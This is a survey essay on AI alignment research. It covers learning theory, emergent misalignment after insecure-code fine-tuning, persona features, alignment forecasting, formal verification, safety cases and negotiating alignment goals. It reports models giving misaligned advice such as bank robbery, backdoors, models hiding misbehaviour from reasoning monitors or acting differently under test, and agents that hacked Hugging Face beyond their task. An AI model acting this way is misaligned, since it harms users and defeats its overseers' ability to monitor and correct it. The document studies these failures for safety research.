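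λ is low when many small changes to a network's parameters leave the loss almost unchanged, which means the solution lies in a broad basin, and high when almost any small change raises the loss. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) explains that in a conventional statistical model λ is half the number of parameters. That rule fails for neural networks, where many different parameter settings compute the same function, so researchers have to estimate λ.

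Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.011 and a λ of 10, while solution B has a loss of 0.010 and a λ of 100. B is slightly more accurate and much more complex.

| Data points (n) | F for A | F for B | Favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1,215 | 2,151 | A |
| about 1.26 million | 14,050 | 14,050 | neither |
| 10 million | 110,161 | 101,612 | B |

A's extra error adds a penalty of 0.001 × n, which grows in proportion to the amount of data. B's extra complexity adds a penalty of 90 × log n, which grows much more slowly. A is preferred until the two penalties are equal, at about 1.26 million data points, and B is preferred after that. More data of exactly the same kind can therefore change the preferred solution.

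Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry about the case where B is the solution the developers intended and A is a shortcut that nearly always works. Below 1.26 million data points, the shortcut would be preferred even though the data single out B as the best solution, so flawless examples would not be enough. If instead A is a sensible general rule and B has memorised quirks of the data, more data makes things worse.

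The formula assumes Bayesian learning, in which a learner considers every setting of the parameters and weights each by how well it explains the data. Real training instead adjusts a single setting step by step to reduce the loss, and may never come near the most probable region. The formula is also an approximation for large n that leaves out smaller terms.

Carroll and colleagues (2025), whose work Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe, tested how far the idea carries over by training transformers to work out a linear rule from examples in the prompt. A network could do this in a general way or memorise the rules that appeared in training. The networks first approached the general solution, which had the lower estimated λ, and later settled on the memorised one. The theory predicts this order if training steps play the role of data points. But the match covers only the order of events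 on a small task, and doesn't forecast when the switch would happen in a commercial model.

*Patterning* (2026) tries to use the theory in reverse, choosing training data to produce a desired internal structure. One of its targets is λ, which determines which algorithm a Bayesian learner favours among several with equal loss. In *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics and Machine Learning Theory* (2024), however, Watanabe notes that parameters in these networks have no unique role, so checking them cannot show whether a model has learned what its designer intended.

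### Whether different networks learn the same things

A physics of networks would be of little use if each network followed its own laws. Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks are converging on a shared way of representing the world. They compared 78 vision networks with different designs and training. For each picture, they checked which other pictures a network represented as most similar to it, and counted how many of these neighbours two networks had in common. The networks that performed well on a wide range of tasks resembled one another more than the weaker ones did.

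Huh and colleagues also compared vision networks with language models, giving one the pictures and the other the captions. Better language models matched the vision networks more closely, although they had learned from text. But the highest score was about 0.16, where 1 would mean identical neighbours. They left open whether this is strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with most of the differences still to explain.

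The networks may also be similar because developers train them on similar data with similar methods, not because they have converged on the one natural description of the world. Results from small networks are mixed too. Chughtai and colleagues (2023) trained networks on problems from group theory, the mathematics of symmetry. All the networks used methods from one family, but which of those methods a network used depended on its random starting point. A tool for reading one network might therefore need rebuilding for the next. Similar neighbours are also weaker evidence than meeting Wentworth and Lorell's conditions for translating concepts, since two people can agree that cats are more like dogs than like lorries and still mean different things by "cat".

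Shai and colleagues (2024) did something closer to ordinary physics, because they predicted what they should find inside a network before they looked. They generated sequences of symbols from a process with three hidden states. An observer who knows the process but cannot see its state has to assign a probability to each state. The three probabilities add up to 1, so they can be plotted as a point in a triangle. Suppose the symbol A appears 80% of the time in one state and 10% of the time in each of the others. An observer who considers the three states equally likely starts at the centre of the triangle. Seeing an A moves the observer to the point (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), before allowing for any change of state. Every further symbol moves the point again. For the process they used, the points that an ideal observer can reach form a fractal.

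Shai and colleagues then trained a small transformer only to predict the next symbol. They found that a simple linear map turned its *activations*, the numbers a network computes as it runs, into points in the triangle, and that these points formed the same fractal. In a second process, different beliefs about the hidden state sometimes led to the same prediction for the next symbol. The network still represented these beliefs differently, although the differences mattered only for predicting later symbols.

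This is probably the best result for the view, since the fractal is too unusual a shape to find by luck. But Shai and colleagues could calculate the fractal only because they had written the process that generated the training data. Nobody knows the hidden states behind the text of the internet. We also can't tell how a system will act just from how it represents the world.

### What insecure code did to GPT-4o

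Betley and colleagues (2025) accidentally found a harder test for any theory of training. They *fine-tuned* GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, by training it further on 6,000 requests for programming help, each followed by code with a security hole. When they then asked it about other things, it gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a set of 48 fixed in advance. They called this *emergent misalignment*. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, recounts that such a model will praise dictators and recommend crimes when nobody has mentioned code.

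The most informative control used the same kind of insecure code, but the user asked for it for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared. The code was just as insecure, so the model must have picked up something about the intent behind it.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect at OpenAI by training models on bad advice about health, law, personal finance and several other subjects. After training on incorrect car maintenance advice, GPT-4o answered a request for ways to make money quickly by suggesting a bank robbery. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. The effect also appeared under reinforcement learning, which gives a model no bad text to imitate. Wang and colleagues suspect that broad misalignment is easy to learn because the model already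 contains a representation of it.

They looked for that representation with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activations down into separate features, in this case 2.1 million. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning, artificially turned each one up, and found ten that strongly controlled misalignment. The most effective was a "toxic persona" feature. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Further training on about 200 harmless examples fully reversed the effect of the insecure code.

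Nadaf found an even more compact mechanism in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Before fine-tuning, he gave the model the same answers twice, once with the speaker described as dangerously reckless and once as carefully cautious, and recorded how its activations differed. The differences lay in overlapping sets of directions across four unrelated subject areas. When he removed those directions from the activations during fine-tuning, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%. Removing an equal number of random directions had no effect. Adding the directions to a model without bad training produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers.

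The intervention that produced the zero also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour it was supposed to learn, which makes the result less impressive. Nadaf's fine-tunes didn't reproduce the effect of intent on behaviour. The models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8.0% for those trained on the educational version.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, confirmed in four other models that turning single features up or down can cause or reverse misalignment, with rates of up to 62%. They also searched a million web documents for text related to those features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination, so the toxic persona may simply come from fiction.

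### One mechanism or several

If a handful of directions controlled misalignment in every model, developers could monitor them. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute that such universal directions exist. They gave copies of the same model different kinds of bad training, then compared the directions that separate misaligned from aligned behaviour in each copy. The directions for bad medical and bad financial advice were similar, scoring 0.77 on a scale where 1 is identical and 0 is unrelated. Those for bad medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated, scoring −0.04.

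Researchers removed a direction found in a model trained on insecure code from a model trained on bad medical advice. The medical model's misaligned answers rose from 4.48% to 15.28%, whereas removing its own direction cut them to 1.30%. A safety measure calibrated on the insecure-code model would therefore have made the medical model more misaligned.

Li and colleagues have a simpler account of what spreads and how far. Before any bad training, they recorded the model's activations for the planned training prompts and for 822 test prompts. Test prompts whose activations were closer to the training average got more harmful answers after fine-tuning. Over 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ranking. They averaged the answers over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best-performing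 layer of each network, and these choices probably make the correlation look stronger than it is. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that activations from before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned the answers would be afterwards.

Developers can compute the measure before training with little compute, but it is fragile. When Li and colleagues added a few random tokens (fragments of text) to the end of a question, the harmfulness of the answers changed considerably and distance no longer predicted it. They had to fit a new direction to the data to recover moderate correlations. Rewriting the training examples from advice into code, or the reverse, reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%, even though the content stayed the same.

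Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found another superficial cause, the length of the answers. They alternated risky and safe financial advice in training, and their model seemed to recover within 40 safe examples and then resist a second round of risky ones. But the safe answers were longer, and once they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and they could misalign the model again. Sudden changes inside the network, which earlier researchers had taken as a sign of misalignment setting in, did not consistently accompany changes in behaviour. The study tested only one model, but it makes quick reversals like the one at OpenAI look less dependable.

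Emergent misalignment therefore both supports and weakens the case for searching for laws. The effect recurs in many models, and researchers can cause or prevent it by changing a tiny part of their internal activity, which would be unlikely if the behaviour had no compact explanation. Yet no theory predicted it, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the reason narrow training has such broad effects as still contested.

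Singular learning theory suggests a reason. "Give bad answers" may be a simpler solution than "give bad answers about code and good ones about everything else", and so have a lower λ. This fits what Zhang and colleagues found when they varied the learning schedule to look for a solution that matched the bad data equally well but behaved better elsewhere. They found no strong example. But the explanation came after the results, and it remains a guess until someone estimates λ for both solutions and shows that the difference is large enough.

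### A retreat from reverse engineering

In late 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering, which tries to understand networks completely. The team now starts with a measurable task that stands in for a safety goal and tries the simplest methods first, such as prompting the model, reading its written reasoning or adjusting its activations. It develops more elaborate methods only if these fail.

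Neel Nanda, who leads the team, gave an example in his 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Anthropic's researchers had been studying whether a Claude model could tell when it was being tested, and simple adjustments to its activations worked better than complex methods. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reported that Nanda considers the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead" and sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking.

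This weakens the argument of Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues, who had cited interpretability's early successes as evidence that deep understanding was achievable. It matters less for learning mechanics, whose proponents never promised to explain every part of a network. But the team's other reason, that research should be shown to be useful on today's models, applies to both, because if a simple adjustment works, developers may not need to know why.

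One reader of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that the most important breakthroughs rarely come with a plan for their use, and that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world. That is true of Newton, but also of many people whose theories changed nothing, so a funder can't use it to decide which work to support. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* calls the new approach "quietly broken" for keeping interpretability's tools while judging them by a chosen practical measure. This is dangerous because a tool can do well on that measure for reasons nobody understands and then fail on a model that works differently.

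Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues respond to the pragmatists by citing the history of steam engines. Engineers built working engines by tinkering, but accidents multiplied as they raised temperatures and pressures, and safety came to depend on thermodynamics. The example supports using theory to deal with more extreme conditions. But the theory came after people had died, and that delay is tolerable only if society can survive the accidents.

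Others doubt that there is one theory to find. In *AI Theory*, Zhou (2025) expects a patchwork of local laws, each reliable within its own range. He compares them to the formula engineers use for the sideways force of an earthquake on a building, an ugly collection of fitted constants that decades of practice have shown to work. He would change his mind if somebody found a single quantity that accurately predicted the behaviour of language models, image generators and AI agents alike. For alignment researchers, even a law that covered only fine-tuning would be valuable, provided they knew where it stopped working. Such laws may be less dependable than the earthquake formula, though, because the next AI model may differ from the last much more than the next earthquake will.

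### Forecasting misalignment before training

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) turn this ambition into a benchmark of more than 5,000 questions, covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 types of failure, such as flattery or deception. For each question, a forecaster receives a model, a dataset and a type of failure, and must estimate the probability that fine-tuning will noticeably increase the failure. The researchers reserved the five most capable models and some of the datasets for the final test, so that a method developed on weaker models had to predict the behavior of stronger ones.

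When simply asked, leading AI models did about as well at this as guessing, which would score 50%. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5 51.0%. Chen and colleagues did better by having one AI system inspect the dataset and rate how consistently and broadly it encouraged misbehaviour. They then used a simple statistical model to combine these ratings with how common the failure was in earlier experiments and how prone the AI model had been to it beforehand. Given one case in which the failure emerged and one in which it didn't, this method ranked them correctly about 80% of the time.

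The method's probabilities were only moderately informative. Failures emerged in about 22% of the test cases, so always forecasting 22% would give an average squared error of about 0.17, compared with the method's 0.134. Chen and colleagues also measured failures with multiple-choice questions. Models usually did better on those questions when the forecasts were used to remove suspect examples from real training data, but it was unclear whether the models behaved better in open conversation.

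This forecasting is useful, but it isn't yet physics, because it doesn't explain why training goes wrong. The method uses past failures to identify which datasets look dangerous, so it is little help with a kind of training that nobody has tried before.

The strongest support for this view would be a theory that correctly predicted a failure nobody had yet observed. Researchers might estimate λ and a few other quantities in small networks, then predict that a dataset which human readers and AI auditors consider harmless will make a much larger model misaligned. They would state roughly how many examples it takes, how often the model will misbehave and on which subjects. They would also name a dataset that looks alarming but will do no harm, because a theory that predicted harm from every dataset would be right about some of them by default. If other researchers then trained the model and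 confirmed the predictions, they would have a law that predicted something they could not have learned by reading the data. If the law also held for a model capable enough to recognise a test and hide its behaviour, the case for theory first would be weaker too.

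## The case for treating alignment as engineering

Some researchers think alignment should be treated as engineering rather than as physics or diplomacy. Engineers made bridges, aircraft and medical devices safe by specifying what each had to withstand, testing it, leaving a margin for error and repairing whatever broke. When they lacked a theory, they used formulas fitted to data. On this view, alignment is a matter of reliability, and people need to know how often an AI system will fail and how badly.

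*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) contrasts showing what a system can do with showing what nobody can make it do. Most AI research does not attempt the second. A few good examples are enough to show that a model can write a sonnet, but to show that nobody can get it to help with a nerve agent, a developer has to rule out every attempt, including those nobody has thought of yet. If a model passes 99.9% of a safety test, the informative part is therefore the 0.1% it failed.

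### A guarantee in three parts

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) want to meet this standard with mathematics. Their guarantee has three parts. A *world model* describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A *specification* states precisely which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* proves that the system will meet the specification if the world behaves as the model describes, or at least puts an upper limit on the probability that the system won't.

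For a self-driving car, the world model would cover the car's sensors, the roads, the weather and the behaviour of other drivers. The specification would be a ranked list of rules, so that the car could cross a solid line to avoid hitting a child. The verifier would check the car against these rules in every scenario the model covers. The car would also monitor whether the model's assumptions still held and, if they did not, hand over to a backup system with a shorter list of core rules. The neural networks that do the driving could remain as hard to understand as they are now.

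A verifier needs a world model to check the effects of a system's outputs as well as the outputs themselves. For example, it can identify advice to mix two cleaning products as harmful only if the model includes how the fumes affect a person's lungs.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't give this much assurance. If a car drives a million miles without a human having to intervene, they say, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. Even that is generous, because a car with exactly that failure rate would have a 37% chance of driving a million miles without a failure. The estimate also stops being valid if other drivers get used to self-driving cars and become more aggressive around them. Similarly, an AI system that can recognise a test may behave differently in ordinary use.

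A proof can fail in practice because its world model may be wrong. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof covering n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an ε of one in 10,000 and 1,000 steps, that bound is about 90%, which is far too low for a nuclear power station. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit so that others can check them. They add that an AI system that can reliably carry out complicated plans would have to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. But such a model might exist only inside the AI system, in a form nobody can audit. They accept that a model of human behaviour may have to be less accurate for people to understand it.

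The specification is probably harder still. It is fairly easy to state that a DNA synthesiser must never produce certain pathogens. To state that a chatbot must never give harmful advice, someone has to define harm and what it means for advice to cause it. A simpler stand-in for harm would run into Goodhart's law. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications by how much safety they would provide, and nobody has one at the top level, which "completely encodes all things that humans might want, in all contexts". Every guarantee therefore depends on a specification that somebody chose, including how much risk it allows, and no proof can show that they chose well.

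### From gatekeepers to firewalls

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) based its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, directed by Dalrymple, on these ideas. ARIA funded nine research teams to apply them, and *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, 2025) describes two. One team wanted to coordinate millions of electric cars, heat pumps and home batteries on the power grid, using AI agents that learn by trial and error. Grid operators had not adopted such agents because nobody could guarantee their safety.

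ARIA has since changed the programme considerably. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says he cancelled a competition for a team to train specialised AI for the work because general models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. He had also thought he would probably select nobody. Ammann says in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan she wrote in May 2026 as the new director, that the £18 million set aside for this went into mathematical tools instead.

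The original plan for this mathematical programme also aimed for a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only through verified "gatekeepers". Ammann now considers timely international agreement on this less likely, so the programme has given up that aim, its most ambitious, and concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because formal verification has already worked there. HACMS, an American military research programme, put verified software into real systems, including a crewed helicopter, and the verified parts withstood attacks by teams of testers. The difficulty was the human labour, which grew quickly with the size of the software, but AI may reduce it. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* reports that DeepMind's AI agents helped verify parts of the encryption behind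 the messaging service Signal in a four-week project. The agents found no new flaws, but when they examined old versions with known flaws, they identified those flaws and could not complete the proof. People still reviewed the work at key stages, and the Signal Foundation's earlier proofs had made it quicker.

None of this verifies what an AI system is trying to do, but it could limit the damage. An agent that tried to break into a power station, for example, would find fewer holes in the firewall. But attackers have broken into some formally verified systems by exploiting the physical hardware. Ammann also observes that as proofs become easier to produce, trust depends more on the specifications and assumptions behind them, which people will have to audit carefully.

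### What no verifier can do

Verifying the trained network itself would be more ambitious. Agarwal (2026) argues in *No Certificate for Alignment* that no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable at once if the system must behave well on an unlimited range of inputs. A sound verifier never approves a misaligned system, a complete one never rejects an aligned system, and a tractable one finishes in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the network. A verifier can have any two of these properties. Exact solvers are sound and complete for certain networks but may take exponentially long. Faster tools stay sound by certifying only a limited range of inputs. A verifier that approves every system is complete and tractable but not sound.

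Part of the difficulty is computational. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that checking even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, so no method can do it quickly in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. For systems that can run any program, no method can always give the right answer, however long it takes. Agarwal notes that this second result does not strictly apply to today's language models, because they have limited memory and precision.

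The other difficulty is that testers can try only finitely many inputs. Agarwal illustrates this with a system that receives a number between 0 and 1 and answers yes if the number is above its threshold. The system counts as aligned if it says yes to at least 95% of the range, so its threshold can be at most 0.05. A system with a threshold of 0.04 is aligned and one with a threshold of 0.06 is not, but their answers differ only between 0.04 and 0.06. Both answer yes to all nine tests at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, so a sound verifier that relies on those tests has to reject both. More tests would narrow the gaps between tested numbers but never remove them.

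However, a single test at 0.05 would separate the two systems. The general result works by putting the boundary between good and bad systems in a gap between the tests after the verifier has chosen them, but an engineer often knows where the limit is and can test there. The argument also assumes that the verifier sees only the system's answers. Someone who can look inside the system can read the threshold, just as a mathematician can prove that a sorting program works on infinitely many lists by studying its code. In a network with billions of parameters, though, looking inside brings back the problem of computation.

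That problem is about the worst case. Finding the shortest delivery route is also extremely hard in general, yet delivery companies routinely plan good routes. Developers can also choose to build networks that are easier to verify. Großmann, who thinks general guarantees are out of reach, accepts that the results do not rule out success with restricted systems and properties. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) extends the three-way conflict to finite systems, but again for a verifier that must handle all of them.

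The worst case matters most when somebody is trying to produce it. A delivery company planning its routes has no such opponent, but Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a malicious developer could hide a *backdoor* in a model, a secret trigger for bad behaviour that is cryptographically hard to find.

### Safety cases

Developers who cannot certify every system can still make what safety-critical industries call a *safety case* for one system. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

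Suppose a company wants an AI agent to answer customers' questions without leaking their data. The company's safety case might claim that the agent cannot open other customers' records, that a monitor will stop it if it does, and that a limit on outgoing messages will keep any leak small. The company could support the claim about records with a proof about the access software, and the claim about the monitor with the results of staged attacks. A critic can then see which claim each piece of evidence supports.

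Safety cases often rely on several safeguards. If two safeguards each fail once in a thousand times, and their failures are independent, both fail together only once in a million. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a car that detects objects with both cameras and radar. But two AI monitors trained on similar data may miss the same attacks, so both could fail together close to once in a thousand times. The company would have to show that its safeguards fail for different reasons.

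A model can also do harm before anyone deploys it. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), an unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems during internal testing. OpenAI tightened its controls and paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run. Writing on OpenAI's behalf in September 2026, Lehane called for mandatory national safety requirements based on what a system can do (*The AI policy window is open. We need to act*).

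Such rules could require a safety case before a frontier training run begins, when the model doesn't exist yet. The developer could forecast how the model will turn out, but forecasts based on training data are still only moderately informative. A better case would rely on the model's surroundings during training, such as its network connections and permissions, because the developer can test those in advance.

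### Rules, alarms and fifty years of aviation

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, expects safety to come from many imperfect layers of defence. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, he writes that alignment "is not about loving humanity; it's about robust reasonable compliance". He thinks an AI system should follow its specification exactly where the specification is clear. Elsewhere it should follow the spirit of the rules as ordinary people understand them, much as a jury would, even when an adversary supplies part of its input. The logician Kurt Gödel claimed to have found a contradiction in the US Constitution that would permit a dictatorship. Barak wants AI systems that could notice such a loophole but would be reasonable enough not to use it.

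Barak accepts the drawback that his proposal rules out an AI version of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be false and did not treat it as an attack. He would leave it to people to decide when to break the rules. He also says that nobody yet knows how to make compliance robust, so his proposal is a goal for engineers rather than a finished method.

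Barak considers detection more important than prevention. An attacker can keep trying a model that merely refuses dangerous requests until one attempt succeeds, but has to escape a monitor's notice every time. If each dangerous request independently had only a 10% chance of being caught, a monitor would miss all 50 requests in a series about 0.5% of the time. But a clever attacker would look for a disguise that works every time. Großmann cites work by Ball and colleagues (2026), who constructed language models for which no efficient filter can tell certain harmful prompts from harmless ones.

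Barak uses aviation to argue that AI will not automatically become safer as it improves. Commercial flying now has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, but the fatality rate per distance travelled took around 50 years to fall by a factor of about a hundred, or roughly 9% a year. The same drop in ten years would require a fall of about 37% a year. Airlines also had a simple measure of success, whether the plane landed safely, while a general-purpose AI system can go wrong in as many ways as human intelligence can. Barak proposes always devoting a fixed and sufficiently large share of computing power to safety, rather than waiting for the market to demand it.

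In *Bounded Alignment*, Minai (2025) would settle for AI behaviour that is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects. He thinks we should expect no more of advanced AI than of well-behaved people and trained animals, because the independence and creativity that make an agent useful also allow it to deceive and disobey. This standard is realistic for a single agent, but an AI model may do millions of jobs in the time a person does one, so even rare failures could add up to many.

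### A thousand failures a day

If a model fails once in a million uses and people use it a billion times a day, it fails a thousand times a day. Even at the rate of fatal accidents in commercial aviation, it would fail about 60 times a day. To get down to one failure a day, developers would need a rate of one in a billion.

Repeated repair works best on failures that are common and mild. A thousand rude replies a day would be a nuisance, but engineers could tell within a day or two whether a repair had halved the rate. That many deleted hospital databases would be a disaster. At a billion uses a day, a failure that occurs once in a trillion uses would happen about once every three years, so engineers might have no examples before one that did serious harm.

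The multiplication also treats the failures as independent. Copies of an AI model share the same parameters, so a prompt that makes one fail will probably make the rest fail too, whereas one plane crash does not cause another elsewhere. Großmann adds that a system able to copy itself could spread a single failure, and that competition may favour systems that survive at the expense of alignment. An average failure rate of one in a million could therefore mean years with few or no failures, followed by a great many at once.

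### Whether there will be a second chance

The engineering approach assumes that people survive their mistakes. The theorists discussed in the second section doubt this because the first serious failure may be final. Both sides have used bridges to argue the point. Almost any random arrangement of steel and concrete would collapse, but nearly all newly finished bridges stay up because engineers do not choose designs at random. The fork example met the same objection, since developers do not choose reward functions at random either.

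Pessimists reply that engineers can design a bridge that will stand, while nobody can yet design a superhuman AI system that would be safe. But people built bridges for thousands of years before they had exact models, and many of those bridges fell. Dalrymple and colleagues cite estimates that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that the rate later dropped below 0.4% per decade, which they credit to a deeper theory of structures. This history suggests that builders can start without a theory but eventually need one.

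Investigators can also examine a bridge after it falls. A capable AI system, however, might hide its failure or resist repair, and we can't learn from the comparison with bridges whether it would.

The incident that led OpenAI to tighten its controls is more direct evidence. In 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Großmann recounts that METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, called this a misalignment incident because agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and carried on. People found out, investigated and changed the controls, so at least one serious failure by capable agents was survivable, and developers learned from it. Those agents did not prevent anyone from correcting them, so the incident is weak evidence about agents that could prevent correction. It does suggest that some failures will be recoverable, and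 that the disagreement is about how capable a system must be before its failures are not.

Barak is more optimistic than most and thinks humanity could survive even an unaligned superintelligence. He compares such a system to Kim Jong Un, whom he considers one of the most misaligned people who ever lived. Kim has an estimated 50-plus nuclear bombs, and the world has so far survived. But other countries are much stronger than North Korea, so the comparison is reassuring only if the AI system would also face something much stronger than itself.

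### Repairs without a theory

In August 2026 Anthropic reported a study in which AI systems working as automated alignment researchers reduced all ten of the alignment failures they targeted. This supports treating alignment as engineering, because the repairs did not require a general theory of what agents are or why training goes wrong. It also suggests that some of the work could go much faster than it did in aviation, where human investigators had to work out each lesson.

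Barak expects AI to help safety researchers a great deal, but he rejects the plan of building an expert AI scientist to solve alignment before anyone deploys powerful agents. He doubts deployment will wait, since he expects companies to be using capable agents widely by the time the scientist is ready. He also thinks safety needs infrastructure more than one brilliant idea. For example, researchers knew of weaknesses in MD5, a method for checking that nobody has altered a file, in 1996, and practical attacks followed in 2004, but many systems still used it in 2020. An automated researcher could have found the flaw sooner, but that would not have made anyone install the replacement.

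Success on ten chosen failures is also limited evidence about stronger systems. Somebody had to identify each failure and find a way to measure it, and theorists worry most about failures that a system would conceal. Measured improvement can be misleading even in current models. Großmann cites an experiment by Deckenbach and colleagues (2026) in which models trained on texts describing how safety evaluations work then refused more harmful requests in safety tests. He also cites findings that when developers train a model against a monitor that reads its reasoning, the model may learn to hide its misbehaviour. A human or automated researcher judged by test scores could produce either effect unintentionally.

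Engineers could learn more by giving automated researchers a weak model to repair, then applying the same methods unchanged to a much stronger one. Other people would choose the failures to look for in the stronger model and keep them secret until the repairs were complete. If the repairs still worked, this would be good evidence that engineers can make progress on stronger systems without a general theory. The evidence would be weaker if the model could tell it was being tested, because nobody would know whether the repairs had removed the failures or only taught the model to avoid them during tests.

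## The case that the goal of alignment has to be negotiated

An engineer who repairs a model has to know what counts as a failure. If the model deletes hospital databases, everyone can agree it has failed. But suppose a seventeen-year-old asks a chatbot whether she should have an abortion. Some people would call it a failure if the chatbot gave her a neutral list of clinics, and others would call it a failure if it suggested she talk to her priest. More testing can't settle the disagreement, because the testers would first have to agree on how to grade the answers. Some researchers conclude that people have to keep negotiating the goal of alignment, because no theory will supply it.

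### The vase that nobody mentioned

Even a goal that everybody shares is hard to write down. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compared a machine's reward to an employment contract and drew on economists' explanations of why nearly all contracts are incomplete. Nobody can foresee every situation, writing terms takes time, and some terms would be useless because no court could check whether the parties had kept them.

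Suppose a robot earns one point for each box it carries across a room, and a vase stands on the shortest route. The robot can carry 20 boxes an hour if it knocks the vase over, but only 18 if it goes round. Breaking the vase loses it no points, so a robot that maximises its points will break it. A removal man paid by the box has the same incentive under his contract, but he walks round the vase because he knows that people don't want their belongings smashed, that the customer would be angry, and that a court might make his employer pay. These unwritten expectations fill the gaps in his contract.

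The owner could subtract 50 points for breaking the vase, but that would not protect the laptop on the floor. If she subtracted points for breaking "anything valuable" instead, the robot would have to know that a child's drawing may be valuable. If she penalised every change to the room except the movement of boxes, the robot would have a reason to stop her from moving the vase herself. In a fire, the robot should knock the vase over if that clears somebody's way out. A room described by only 30 yes-or-no facts, such as whether anyone is asleep, has more than a billion possible states. She can't write an instruction for each, so she has to use general rules, which somebody has to interpret.

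Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wanted researchers to build AI that could fill the gaps as the removal man does, by drawing on culture and law. That was harder in 2018 than it is now, because today's language models have learned from text that people dislike broken vases. But a system can learn a norm without following it, and unlike the removal man, it has no job to lose. Relying on shared norms also fails when people disagree about them. If the vase holds a woman's ashes and her two sons disagree about whether anyone may move it, the robot can't resolve their dispute by learning more facts about the vase.

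### Who ranks the principles

The written principles that developers often give language models leave similar gaps. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) draws on hermeneutics, the study of interpretation, to argue that general principles rarely determine how they apply to a particular case. It cites findings that when people compare two answers to train a model, the principles conflict or favour neither answer in a substantial share of cases.

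In practice, annotators often make the choice between principles when they judge which of two answers is better. When a frightened patient asks about a diagnosis, an annotator who puts reducing anxiety first prefers a different answer from one who puts completeness first. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) compares annotators to judges, who also have to apply conflicting abstract principles, but finds that annotators have far more unexamined freedom. It proposes ways to measure this freedom and applies them to two public training datasets to show which principles annotators implicitly put first. It warns that without such scrutiny, developers risk "alignment-washing", which creates a false sense of ethical compliance.

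Razeghi adds that many of these judgements show up only in a deployed model's answers, so an auditor who examines a fixed collection of answers from elsewhere can miss them. So publishing a model's principles, though useful, doesn't show the public how the model will rank them.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed *coherent extrapolated volition* (CEV) as a way to keep anyone's present opinions from deciding the goal of alignment. He described it as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", and were more like the people we wished we were. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, unaware that the diamond is in box B. An AI that followed Fred's extrapolated wish would give him box B instead of the empty box he asked for.

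The AI would extrapolate everyone's wishes in this way and act only where they *cohered*, that is, agreed strongly enough. It would also hold back if it was too uncertain, and Yudkowsky wanted objections to count for more than support. He designed CEV to prevent a handful of programmers from imposing their morality on everybody else forever. If the citizens of ancient Athens had built a machine to enforce their values, it might still be defending slavery. CEV would leave room for people to outgrow their moral mistakes. It would also remove one reason to fight over who builds the machine first, since any builder who used it faithfully should get the same result.

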